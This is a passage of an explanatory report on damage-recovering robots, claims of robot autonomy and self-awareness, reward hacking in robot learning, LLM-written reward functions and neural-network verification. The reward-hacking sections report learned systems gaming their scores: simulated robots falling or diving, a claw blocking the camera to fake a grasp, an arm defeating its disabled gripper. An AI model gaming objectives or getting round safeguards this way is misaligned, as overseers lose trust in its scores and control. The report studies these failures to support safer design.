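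The broadest results come from the company Skild AI. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. Training took roughly 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of history, including what happened before a fall, while most earlier walking policies used a fraction of a second.

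When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a Go2, the robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back, and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. They also cut off the robot's lower legs. It stepped on the spot at first, then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. This took seven to eight seconds according to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption. Neither kind of damage was in the training set. This is the best evidence that such policies can handle damage their designers did not anticipate, but the researchers do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

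Most other work still trains and tests robots on a list of known failures. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), for example, uses an intact robot and three kinds of leg failure. *FT-WBC* (2026) adds that existing studies cover almost entirely walking. Handling a failure is harder for a walking robot with an arm, because the arm shifts the robot's balance and a failed leg affects what the arm can reach.

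The times in the next table come from different robots and kinds of damage, so they give only a rough idea of the differences.

| | Repair the self-model | Search stored gaits | Use an adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A model of the intact body | Two weeks of simulation per robot design | Training on many simulated bodies or faults |
| Time to recover | Eight minutes of retraining for the 2022 arm, plus data collection; 30 minutes of data collection for the 12-motor walker | About a minute | From under a second to several seconds, sometimes longer |
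| Diagnosis | Yes, if people can read the model | No | Only if the software outputs estimates |
| Main weakness | The repaired model may be wrong | The map may contain no suitable gait | The damage may be too different from the training |

The best choice depends mostly on how much time the robot has. Only an adaptive policy is fast enough to prevent a fall. A robot lying safely on the ground has time for a minute of trials, and if a robot has to work for months with a bent arm, it is worth spending half an hour correcting its self-model. A robot could use all three in turn, starting with the fastest, but none of these projects tested that combination.

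## Autonomy and self-awareness: what is claimed

Several of the robots described so far recovered from damage with movements that nobody had designed. Researchers and journalists often call such robots autonomous, and some call them self-aware. These are different claims, and the first is hard to assess because "autonomous" has several meanings. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers in robotics and artificial life use the word and found no agreed definition.

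### Five senses of autonomy

In engineering, "autonomous" most often means working without an operator. Rodney Brooks, for example, used it for robots that carry their own power supply and computers. Even a robot that replays a fixed sequence of movements meets this standard, although Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano objected that such a robot is hardly autonomous if the experimenter dictates most of its behaviour.

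Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a second sense of autonomy in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, the input from its sensors. One of their examples is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, checks inside, and then pulls the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of interruptions. Evolution supplied the routine, and the wasp can't learn that it is failing. The two-joint arm with the wrong forearm length can't learn this either, so it would stop 3 cm below the cup every time.

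Russell and Norvig don't expect an agent to be completely autonomous from the start, because without experience or help from its designer it would have to act randomly. The 2006 and 2019 robots did begin with random movements.

A third sense of autonomy is adapting to unforeseen change. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) use "autonomously" this way in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* to describe their robot's recovery from damage. The researchers chose the damage themselves, so it was unforeseen only in the sense that the software had no advance information about it. The recovery methods described earlier also work for only some kinds of damage.

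Some authors go further and expect an autonomous system to choose its own goals. Froese and colleagues warn that writers in this field tend to use words such as "goal" and "purpose" as loose metaphors. Stan Franklin, for instance, wrote that a human and a thermostat share the same overriding concern of what to do next. None of the robots chose a goal in the ordinary sense of the word. The 2006 robot came closest, because its software selected its own experiments. But people wrote the rule for selecting them and, according to Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, gave the robot "a directive to move".

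The fifth sense of autonomy comes from theoretical biology. An organism continually produces the parts and processes that keep it in existence, and in doing so maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Biologists in this tradition call this autopoiesis. Froese and colleagues use the broader term constitutive autonomy for systems that create and maintain their own identity. A robot does not qualify, because it still exists as a unit when it is not operating.

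Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, makes the contrast more precise by separating three meanings of metabolism. In the weakest, a system depends on energy, as every robot does. In a stronger one, it has its own store of energy for its activities. Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises" of around 1950 met this standard, since they stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. In the full biological meaning, an organism also uses matter and energy to build and repair its body. When the 2006 robot lost part of a leg, the software shortened the leg in its model but did not repair the physical leg.

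The table applies the five senses to four of the robots. Many of the answers are matters of degree.

| | Four-legged robot, 2006 | Six-legged robot, 2015 | Four-joint arm, 2019 | One-camera arm, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without an operator | Partly; in later tests people measured its tilt | Largely, once recovery starts | Yes, while collecting data and doing tasks | Yes, but people supplied the obstacle's position |
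| Relies on its own experience | Partly; people supplied the parts list and physics | Little before damage, more afterwards | Mostly | Mostly, except for the motion of two joints |
| Adapts to unforeseen change | Yes, to a shortened leg | Yes, if a stored gait still works | Yes, to a deformed part | Yes, to a bent link |
| Chooses its own goals | No; people chose distance travelled | No; people chose forward speed | No; people chose moving objects and writing | No; people chose tracing a spiral and avoiding an obstacle |
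| Maintains its own body | No | No | No | No |

The robots do best on adaptation. In 2007 Froese and colleagues judged that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour, but that most research did not address whether the agents could constitute themselves. The same is true of the walking policies of 2025 and 2026. People still choose the robots' objectives and repair their bodies.

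Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, also asks how far a system can examine and change the mechanisms that direct it. Lipson and Juan Zagal built a robot that did this in a limited way. One controller earned rewards for chasing blue dots of light and avoiding red ones, while a second controller modelled the first one's behaviour. When the researchers reversed the rewards, the second controller swapped red and blue in the incoming sensor data. The robot adapted after four to ten physical experiments. By Boden's standard, it had more autonomy than the other robots, but people still decided which dots earned rewards.

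### Lipson's argument for a primitive self-awareness

The claim of self-awareness comes mainly from Hod Lipson, who worked on the robots of 2006, 2019 and 2025. Pieced together from interviews and university announcements, his argument runs as follows:

1. Picturing oneself in future situations is a building block of self-awareness.
2. These robots learn to simulate themselves in situations that have not happened yet.
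3. Self-awareness comes in degrees, which depend on how accurately and how far ahead a system can simulate itself.
4. The robots therefore have a primitive form of self-awareness.

The argument needs the third step because having a building block of something doesn't mean having a little of it. A brick, for example, is not a primitive house. In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?*, Lipson calls the idea that a system is self-aware to the degree that it can simulate itself "the basic hypothesis".

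He has also stated the conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In the 2019 announcement by Evarts, he said that the arm's ability was "on the path to machine self-awareness", which does not imply that the arm was self-aware. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) quoted him as calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness". He added that the kind in the study was "trivial compared to that of humans, but you have to start somewhere". Critics should address this modest version rather than the Scientific American headline, "Robots Become Self-Aware".

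#### Is imagining oneself a building block?

There is good evidence that people's experience of their bodies depends on an internal model. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reviews some of it in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008). One woman born without forearms or legs had felt them for as long as she could remember. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the person begins to feel the strokes in the rubber one. In both cases the experience does not match the actual body, presumably because it follows the brain's model.

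This supports Lipson's first premise as a claim about humans, although the evidence concerns the experience of having a body now, not the ability to picture a future. It doesn't show that a body model is sufficient for awareness. Metzinger points out that parts of the human self-model work unconsciously.

Lipson also told Scientific American that the 2006 robot developed "phantom limb" syndrome, because its model sometimes included limbs that did not exist. The comparison is loose, because people with the syndrome feel a missing limb, whereas the robot's software contained an incorrect description of its body. Few people would use the term for the two-joint arm, although its model makes the same kind of error by including 3 cm of forearm that does not exist.

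#### Do the robots do it?

Robots that learn models of their own bodies are self-aware in a narrow sense. The robots of 2006 and 2019 used learned self-models to plan movements before making them. The 2015 robot is a poor example because engineers built its simulator, so the robot did not learn the model itself.

Evarts's example of human imagination is someone picturing a walk along the beach on a warm day, which involves a place, probably some memories, and the thought of being there. A prediction of the gripper's position has none of these. Lipson says the difference is one of degree, and that "Where is my hand going to move?" is the same question as "Why am I here?" on a shorter time horizon. This is hard to accept, since a robot that predicted its hand's position a year from now would still only be predicting a position, and would be no closer to asking why it exists.

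#### Would a factory simulator qualify?

Engineers can simulate an industrial arm very accurately before they install it. If self-awareness increases with the accuracy and time horizon of the simulation, the simulator might seem more self-aware than the 2019 arm, whose predictions were off by about 4 cm.

Lipson's partial answer, given to Quanta Magazine, is that a system needs inputs, outputs and a boundary, "a place where you draw the 'self.'" A program on an engineer's desk simulates a different machine, not itself. But if the engineer copied the program into the arm's own controller, the arm would have sensors, motors, a boundary and an excellent simulation of its own body.

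Many ordinary robots already work in a similar way, using a model of their own bodies that an engineer wrote by hand. Lipson uses such models as the benchmark for learned ones. If the hand-written model is more accurate, his definition seems to make the ordinary robot more self-aware than the learning one. He could accept that, but then primitive self-awareness is already common in factories and his robots did not introduce it. He could instead require that the robot learn the model itself. Learning clearly matters for adaptation, but if two robots use identical models in the same way, it is unclear why the models' origin should affect awareness.

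Lipson's examples suggest he would accept a very broad definition. His team attached vibration sensors to a model bridge so that software could build a picture of its structure and identify weak joints. He told Scientific American that "in a primitive sense" the bridge has a self-image, enough to turn on a red light when something is wrong. By that standard, a self-image is a useful engineering feature with no obvious connection to experience.

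### Does predicting a body involve a point of view?

The equations for the two-joint arm give the hand's position relative to the shoulder, so the arm's body is at the centre of the calculation. This is not yet a point of view, because an engineer could measure everything from a corner of the room instead and the arm would reach the cup equally well.

Drawings made from self-models can mislead in this respect. For the 2022 arm, Lipson described a "gently flickering cloud" that followed the robot as it moved. Columbia Engineering calls this a self-image, but the researchers produced it to see what the network had learned. The robot's planner used the predicted distances and did not need a picture.

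Metzinger discusses the 2006 robot and draws a different conclusion from Lipson's. He accepts that the robot has a self-model and calls this kind of whole-body control "the decisive first step towards becoming an autonomous agent". But he takes the robot as evidence that a self-model can be entirely unconscious and that a system need not be alive to have one. In his view, a self-model on its own is "no more than a system-model", a representation of the system as a whole.

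His theory requires much more for a conscious self. The system must already have conscious states and must place its self-model within a single model of the world. It must also be unable to recognise, within its experience, that the self-model is a model, a property he calls transparency. People looking at a book experience the book, not the brain process that represents it, and he thinks they experience themselves in the same way. To have a first-person perspective, the system must also represent itself as currently directed at something, as a person does when reaching for a cup.

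Metzinger applies the term "transparent" only to conscious states, so a robot without consciousness doesn't meet the transparency condition. This holds even if, as with the 2006 robot, nothing in its software represents the body model as a model.

His theory is open to dispute, and he did not test the robot for consciousness. He treats its self-model as unconscious without arguing the point at length. His argument still shows the gap in Lipson's reasoning, because everything known about how the 2006 robot walked can be explained by its measurements, its candidate models and its search for a gait, without assuming that it experienced anything.

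### Adami's robot dreams

*Science* published the 2006 paper alongside a commentary by Christoph Adami, "What do robots dream of?" According to Conscious Robots' summary of the same title, Adami argued that robots that create and update models of their own structure may adapt better to the world.

*Robot Dreams* (Bownds, 2007) quotes letters to *Science* from the following March that explain its title. Adami compared the robot's simulations to dreams about its earlier actions and asked whether the method could extend to a robot's surroundings. A robot might explore a landscape until an obstacle stopped it, spend the night trying new actions in a model of the landscape, and return the next day with a different approach. "Dreaming" here is an analogy for simulating actions while the body is at rest. Such a robot would need a model of the world as well as of itself, but it would not need to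 have conscious experiences.

R. Conduit replied that human dreams are bizarre mixtures of memories, not simple replays, and asked how replaying events would be better than repeated physical trials. One answer is that simulated trials use few resources and can't break the robot. Lipson, Zykov and Bongard responded instead that their robot did not just replay its experiences but also designed new test movements, many of which looked contorted. They suggested that human dreams may likewise seem strange because they test competing models in the brain.

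That is a hypothesis about people, and the robot provides no evidence for it. The three researchers wrote that robots may have "little or no direct relation to humans and their minds".

### Lipson's replies to his critics

Lipson expects philosophers to reject his definition. His main defence is that it is concrete. He says people describe consciousness with phrases such as "canvas of reality", but robots "force us to translate these vague notions into concrete algorithms and mechanisms". His team can measure a self-model's error. He also argues that it makes more sense to begin with a simple machine than with a human, the most complex conscious being there is.

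These are good reasons to build the robots. A self-model that is 16 cm out has clearly failed a test, which a vague theory of the self can't do. But the test measures only how well the robot predicts its body, even if the result is called self-awareness. Metzinger also wants to break consciousness down into functions that scientists can study, and he does this without assuming that a body model has any awareness.

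Lipson also replies that the work is at an early stage. He hopes that research on robots that model their bodies will converge with research on robots that model their own thinking, such as the robot with two controllers. He told Quanta Magazine that it is "completely a leap of faith" to expect this to reach human-level cognition.

In 2011 Bongard raised a more practical doubt, whether self-models would still work for robots with more than about a dozen moving parts. The humanoid of 2026 learned its shape across 29 joints. This partly resolves his doubt by showing that models of body geometry can scale up, but it is little evidence of whether a robot can model its own thinking.

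### What each sense of autonomy means for safety

A robot that works without an operator may have nobody nearby to notice a fault or press a stop button, so it needs a way to detect its own faults. A self-model can provide this. Columbia Engineering gives the example of a factory robot that detects an unexpected movement and either compensates or calls for help. Calling for help is probably safer near people, at least until someone has checked the compensating movement.

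Russell and Norvig note that, with enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge. What the designer knew about the robot at delivery then becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do later. Lipson, Zykov and Bongard anticipated part of this difficulty in their 2007 letter, where they suggested that as robots form their internal models less directly, engineers may need the indirect methods that researchers use to study human minds.

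A robot that adapts to unforeseen change can move in ways that no one has examined. A limp that gets it home may also make it swing a leg into a space that used to be clear. Lipson and Kwiatkowski warned in 2019 that self-awareness "implies some loss of control", but in these robots any such loss would come from adaptation, whether or not they are self-aware.

A robot that chose its own goals might pursue something its owners did not want, even if they had written every instruction correctly. The four robots in the table do not pose this risk because people set their objectives. A harmful result would have to come from a badly chosen objective, a poor way of pursuing it, or an ordinary fault.

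Switching off a machine that maintained itself as an organism does might destroy it, and Francisco Varela, one of the originators of the theory of autopoiesis, regarded the decision to make such a machine as an ethical problem. If a robot were conscious, people would also have to consider how they treated it. A robot can be dangerous without being conscious or maintaining itself in this way. The 2006 robot adapted without choosing its own goal, and there is no good evidence that it was conscious. A much heavier robot could adapt in the same way and injure someone.

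## Specifying a goal instead of a behaviour

Engineers who give a robot only an objective have less to check than engineers who program its movements, because nobody has written the movements down.

### Tracing a requirement

Suppose the elbow of the two-joint arm must never turn faster than 90° per second. The one-line controller described earlier commands 120° per second when the elbow is 60° short of its target, so an engineer adds a second line that replaces any command above 90 with 90. An inspector can read this line and confirm that no later code overrides it.

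In a learned controller, no single weight corresponds to the requirement, so an inspector can trace it only to the objective, the training data and the tests. The objective may subtract points for speeds above 90° per second, but the search will still keep a faster movement if arriving early earns more points than the penalty removes. The training data may contain no situation in which moving faster would be useful, and the tests cover only the movements that someone tried.

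Designed controllers can also produce movements that nobody specified in advance. In model predictive control, a common method for walking robots, a computer repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement using equations for the robot's dynamics. But the objectives and constraints in the plan are explicit, as *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out, whereas a learned policy is closely tied to the reward used in training. *PACE* (2026) calls designed methods transparent but says they depend on an accurate model and careful tuning.

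Some robots combine the two. In *Walk the PLANC* (2026), a humanoid learns to cross stepping stones by following reference movements calculated from a model. Engineers can trace each foot's intended path to equations, but those equations don't determine how closely the policy will follow it.

Nearly all current research on walking robots starts by training policies in simulation, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). The simulator is then part of the specification, because any simulator error that raises the score can shape the behaviour the robot learns.

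### Scoring a walking robot

An invented example shows how an objective can go wrong. A two-legged robot carries almost all its weight in its torso, whose centre is 1 m above the ground. Each trial lasts 10 seconds, and the score is the number of metres the torso has moved forward by the end.

If the robot leans forward by 5° and stops balancing, it topples like a pole and is lying flat after about 1.2 seconds, with its torso 1 m further forward. Early in the search, the other controllers probably stand still or shuffle forward 20 cm, so falling scores highest. The search then varies the falling controller, and most small changes to it produce another fall.

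The obvious correction is to add one point for every second the torso stays more than 0.8 metres above the ground. The next table compares the two scores for a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second.

| Behaviour | Distance only | Distance plus upright time |
|---|---|---|
| Falls forward immediately | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Stands still | 0 | 10.0 |
| Walks for 3 seconds, then falls | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Walks for the whole trial | 4.0 | 14.0 |
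| Does the same while facing backwards | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Walks, then dives forward just before the end | 4.5 | 14.2 |

With a reward for staying "alive", the robot no longer gains by falling immediately, but standing still now earns more reward than a clumsy attempt to walk. The search may therefore settle on standing still before it finds a stable gait. *Teach Biped Robots to Walk via Gait Principles and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a simulated robot that sometimes stood still to collect this reward.

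A robot scores highest by throwing itself on the ground at the end of the trial. The dive gains about half a metre and loses only 0.3 seconds of upright time. Awarding two points per second upright instead of one would make the dive slightly worse than walking, but a robot that stood still would then earn 20 points, compared with 24 for one that walked the whole way. Ending the trial when the torso drops below 0.8 m would not help either, because by then the torso has already lunged 0.6 m forward.

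Neither score accounts for how hard the feet strike the floor, what the arms do, or whether someone is standing in the way. Engineers can add a term for each of these, but they have to think of it first and then choose its weight.

Researchers call this kind of result reward hacking or specification gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. It compares the score in use with the score people really want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

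J_used(π) > J_used(π′) and J_wanted(π) < J_wanted(π′)

where J is the expected total score. For the walking robot, let π be the fall and π′ the 20 cm shuffle, and suppose that people want distance covered on foot. The fall wins by 1.0 to 0.2 on the first score and loses by 0 to 0.2 on the second. A single reversal like this is enough, so the definition is very strict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. The practical question is whether the search will find the loophole.

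### Evolved robots that met the wrong goal

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolution-like search. They chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such results happen but not how often.

One account resembles the invented example. When Karl Sims first scored his simulated creatures on average ground speed over ten seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He prevented this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

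Peter Krcah had to correct his score more than once when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that never left the ground. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored almost ten times better but still did not jump. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

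In other cases, the score was reasonable but the simulator had a fault. Nick Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that calculated motion in longer time steps for smaller bodies. Their soft robots shrank to a few cells and sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

Some of the surprises were valid solutions. Cully and colleagues' map of gaits for their six-legged robot had a cell for walking without its feet ever touching the ground. The team expected this cell to stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

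In a similar experiment, researchers disabled the gripper of a robot arm, expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open, and they then closed around it. This case is more worrying than the falling creatures because the robot regained an ability that the researchers had deliberately removed. If engineers rely on a disabled part as a safeguard, they should run a search for ways to defeat it, as well as testing it in normal use.

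### Recent cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel with 26 accounts from across machine learning, including several older ones. In one, Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of moving. Such trials normally end when the torso drops below a set height. When the researchers removed this rule, the robot fell over immediately and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The rule was there partly to save computing time, but it had also prevented this behaviour, which nobody had thought to forbid.

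The problem can remain even when people judge the result. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a robot claw and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which only looked like grasping. The researchers then added visual cues to help people judge depth.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The controller found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, but those movements wouldn't have worked in the real game. A robot that plans with a learned self-model could exploit the model's errors in the same way.

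Smaller failures of this kind still occur in research on humanoid robots. *TD-GRPC* (2025) reports that two existing training methods worked well on a simulated Unitree H1 but made the heavier H1-2 walk and run backwards. *FastTD3* (2025) describes a simulated Unitree G1 that learned a natural walk with one standard algorithm. Another algorithm, given the same reward, produced arm movements so abrupt that the gait was unusable on a physical robot, a problem that stronger penalties fixed.

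An objective for adjusting a simulator can have loopholes too. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes software that changes a simulator until the simulated robot's sensor readings match the physical robot's. The researchers tried it on Digit, a humanoid whose policy failed outright at walking backwards. They found that the software could match the readings from the failed attempts by making the simulated robot fail for any reason, including physically implausible ones. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same ways as the original.

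*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested deliberately planted loopholes. A simulated arm had to reach targets, but one region of its workspace gave it a false reward, as if it were holding down a button. A standard algorithm was unlikely to find this region by random movement, but it consistently learned to use the false reward once a target happened to appear there. Because the loopholes were planted, the test gives little evidence of how common loopholes are. It does suggest that a loophole can go unnoticed through much of training and then dominate the arm's behaviour after one chance discovery.

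In most of these cases, the researchers found the problem in a simulator or a laboratory, often by watching the robot instead of reading its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring performance on the real task separately from the reward. For example, counting the walking robot's steps would have exposed the fall at once. Dharna and colleagues advise against trusting any objective, even after extensive testing.

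### Eureka: a language model writes the objective

Most researchers write reward functions by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said that the rewards they designed were not the best possible. Eureka gives the job to a language model, in this case GPT-4:

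1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code for the robot and its surroundings, and writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function, which people supply, scores the trained policies on the real task.
4. The model receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each term in it changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

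GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward functions per task, over five runs of five rounds each. Without the record of individual terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the expert-written rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the summary's figure apparently includes ties.

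The rewards are readable code, which is an advantage over a reward stored in the weights of a neural network. An example that Ma and colleagues print, for a hand turning an object, shows how much a reader can find. GPT-4 added a term called "angular velocity penalty", which applies when the object spins at a speed v above 0.5:

amount subtracted = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (v − 0.5))

Judging by its name, the term should penalize faster spinning more, but the formula penalizes it less. At a speed of 0.6 it subtracts 0.12, and at 1.5 only about 0.001. The term may have done little harm, because Eureka selects rewards by how well the trained policy performs. But for the same reason, the search wouldn't necessarily remove a faulty term. A person who reads the formula can find the mistake in a minute.

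Reading the reward is not enough to predict what the robot will do. The trained policy is still a neural network, and the G1's two gaits show that one reward can produce very different behaviour with different algorithms. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the expert-written ones, so they tended to give high scores where the expert-written rewards gave low ones. A reviewer might reject a good reward of this kind, or learn to approve rewards that look wrong.

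The other gap is the fitness function, which people have to supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects that Eureka can't define good performance by itself. If people chose distance travelled, Eureka could write very readable code that taught the robot to dive. Ma and colleagues partly address this by letting a person describe in words what is wrong with a behaviour. A simulated humanoid trained this way ran a little more slowly but more stably, and a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it. The original score measured success at the task but missed something people cared about.

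*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes warning signs for detecting faults in such rewards automatically, but they raised false alarms on walking tasks, which have no simple line between success and failure. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) has a language model revise the robot's policy as code after each trial. People can then read the policy directly, although the method performs less well on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

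### Does learning mean losing control?

Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 warning about a loss of control is a single sentence in Evarts's announcement, with no argument attached. The same announcement says that robots need to simulate themselves in order to adapt to scenarios "unforeseen by their creators", which suggests the following reasoning:

1. Designers foresee only what they specify.
2. Robots that learn act on body models and behaviours that no one specified.
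3. Designers therefore foresee less of what these robots will do.

The first premise is too strong, because hand-written programs also surprise the people who write them. The simulator that pushed soft robots out of the floor was a hand-written program, and people discovered its faults only when a search used them. Lehman and colleagues also cite a well-known result in computer science, that for many programs there is no way to know the outcome without running them. Designers can also foresee things they never specified, such as a top-heavy robot falling over. A weaker, more defensible premise is that people can usually predict more from a rule they can read than from a set of weights they can't.

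The second premise leaves out what designers still decide. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most humanoid policies are trained for a fixed objective and then frozen, so designers specify the goal and can test the finished policy. But an objective only ranks behaviours, and different behaviours can rank equally. The upright score, for example, gives a robot the same 14 points whether it faces forwards or backwards.

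Limits on speed or force give more protection, since separate code can enforce them whatever the policy does. A limit that depends on a self-model is less reliable. Suppose an arm must keep its hand at least 10 cm from a person, but its self-model underestimates the forearm's length by 3 cm. If the forearm is pointing at the person, the hand can be 7 cm away when the software calculates a distance of 10 cm.

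A third reply, supported by some evidence, is that learned controllers can cope better with disturbances. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots that drove towards a light. The standard hand-coded method steers with slight turns, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. Although spinning looked inefficient, it worked at high speeds where the hand-coded method failed, and it was less sensitive to differences between robots.

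*Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) reports that a learned policy for a six-legged robot withstood larger disturbances than a model predictive controller, but the researchers were testing their own method, in simulation and on flat ground. Learning can also improve designed controllers. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a model predictive controller with learned settings steadied a simulated G1 sooner after a series of pushes than one without learned settings.

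The designers of a robust walking policy may be able to predict more confidently that the robot will stay upright, but less confidently where it will step. Knowing that it will stay upright is enough when the robot is crossing an empty field, but a person standing beside it also needs to know where it will step.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that designers can predict fewer of a learned robot's individual movements. To conclude that people lose control of the robot, we must also assume that they can't control what they can't predict. That assumption is often false, because an operator with a working stop button has some control over a robot even without knowing its next step. But the operator needs time to react, and the falling robot in the example reaches the ground in 1.2 seconds.

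## What can be verified before a learned robot is used

Because an operator may not have time to stop a robot, engineers try to establish before it moves that it will not do certain things. Verification means showing, by proof or testing, that a system meets its specification, an explicit statement of what it must and must not do. For a learned robot, it helps to separate three questions:

1. Is the specification right?
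2. Does the controller meet the specification on a model of the robot and its surroundings?
3. Does the model match the physical robot?

A mathematical proof can answer only the second question. Suppose engineers prove that the elbow controller of the two-joint arm never commands more than 90° per second. The arm can still knock over a lamp at 80° per second, because the specification does not cover collisions. The elbow can also exceed the limit if the motor turns faster than commanded.

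### Bounding a network's outputs

Unlike testing, formal verification covers every input in a chosen set. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose it controls the elbow, and its only input is the gap *g*, the number of degrees by which the elbow falls short of its target:

h₁ = max(0, g)

h₂ = max(0, g − 30)

commanded speed = 2h₁ − 1.5h₂

Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The task is to prove that the speed does not exceed 90° per second for any gap between 0° and 60°.

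The simplest method works out a separate range for each neuron. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 60, and h₂ lies between 0 and 30. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives an upper bound of 120 on the speed, so the method fails to prove the limit. This bound is correct but too high, because no gap produces that combination. When h₁ is 60, h₂ is always 30.

A better method keeps each neuron tied to the input by straight lines. For these gaps, h₁ equals g, while h₂ is never below g − 30 and never above g/2. Putting these lines into the formula for speed gives

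speed ≤ 2g − 1.5(g − 30) = 0.5g + 45, which is at most 75

speed ≥ 2g − 1.5(g/2) = 1.25g, which is at least 0

This proves the limit. The choice of line matters, because the flat line h₂ ≥ 0 is also valid but gives 120 again. Real tools carry such lines through many layers and adjust their slopes to tighten the result.

When straight-line bounds are too loose, a tool can split the problem into cases. If the second neuron is off, the speed is 2g and reaches at most 60. If it is on, the speed is 0.5g + 45 and lies between 60 and 75.

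| Method | Lowest possible speed | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each neuron | −45 | 120 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0 | 75 |
| One case for each state of the second neuron | 0 | 75 |

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. If 300 neurons could each be on or off, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Tools avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound, which discards a whole group of cases as soon as the bounds show that every case in it is safe.

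The proof for the elbow holds only for gaps up to 60°. At a gap of 100°, the same network commands 95° per second. The specification is also incomplete. If the elbow overshoots, the gap is negative, both neurons output zero, and the arm never corrects the mistake. A verifier would still approve the network, because a speed of zero is within the limit. If a replacement gear made the elbow turn 25% faster than commanded, the proven maximum of 75° per second would become about 94° per second on the physical arm.

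### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an influential verification method. It extended a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities to handle networks of ReLU neurons, and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

These networks are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 of them, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 problems based on these networks.

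The problems cover only the advice a network gives in a single range of situations, not what happens as the aircraft fly on and the network keeps giving new advice. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 paper on this wider question, "Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe".

The annual competition gives a good idea of what current tools can do. It has grown from 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. These are some of the 2026 problems:

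| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What a tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone moving in two dimensions | 275 | 6 | The controller steadies the drone |
| Common control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe from every safe state in a bounded space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable in a range of situations |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | The steering stays close to a simpler formula |
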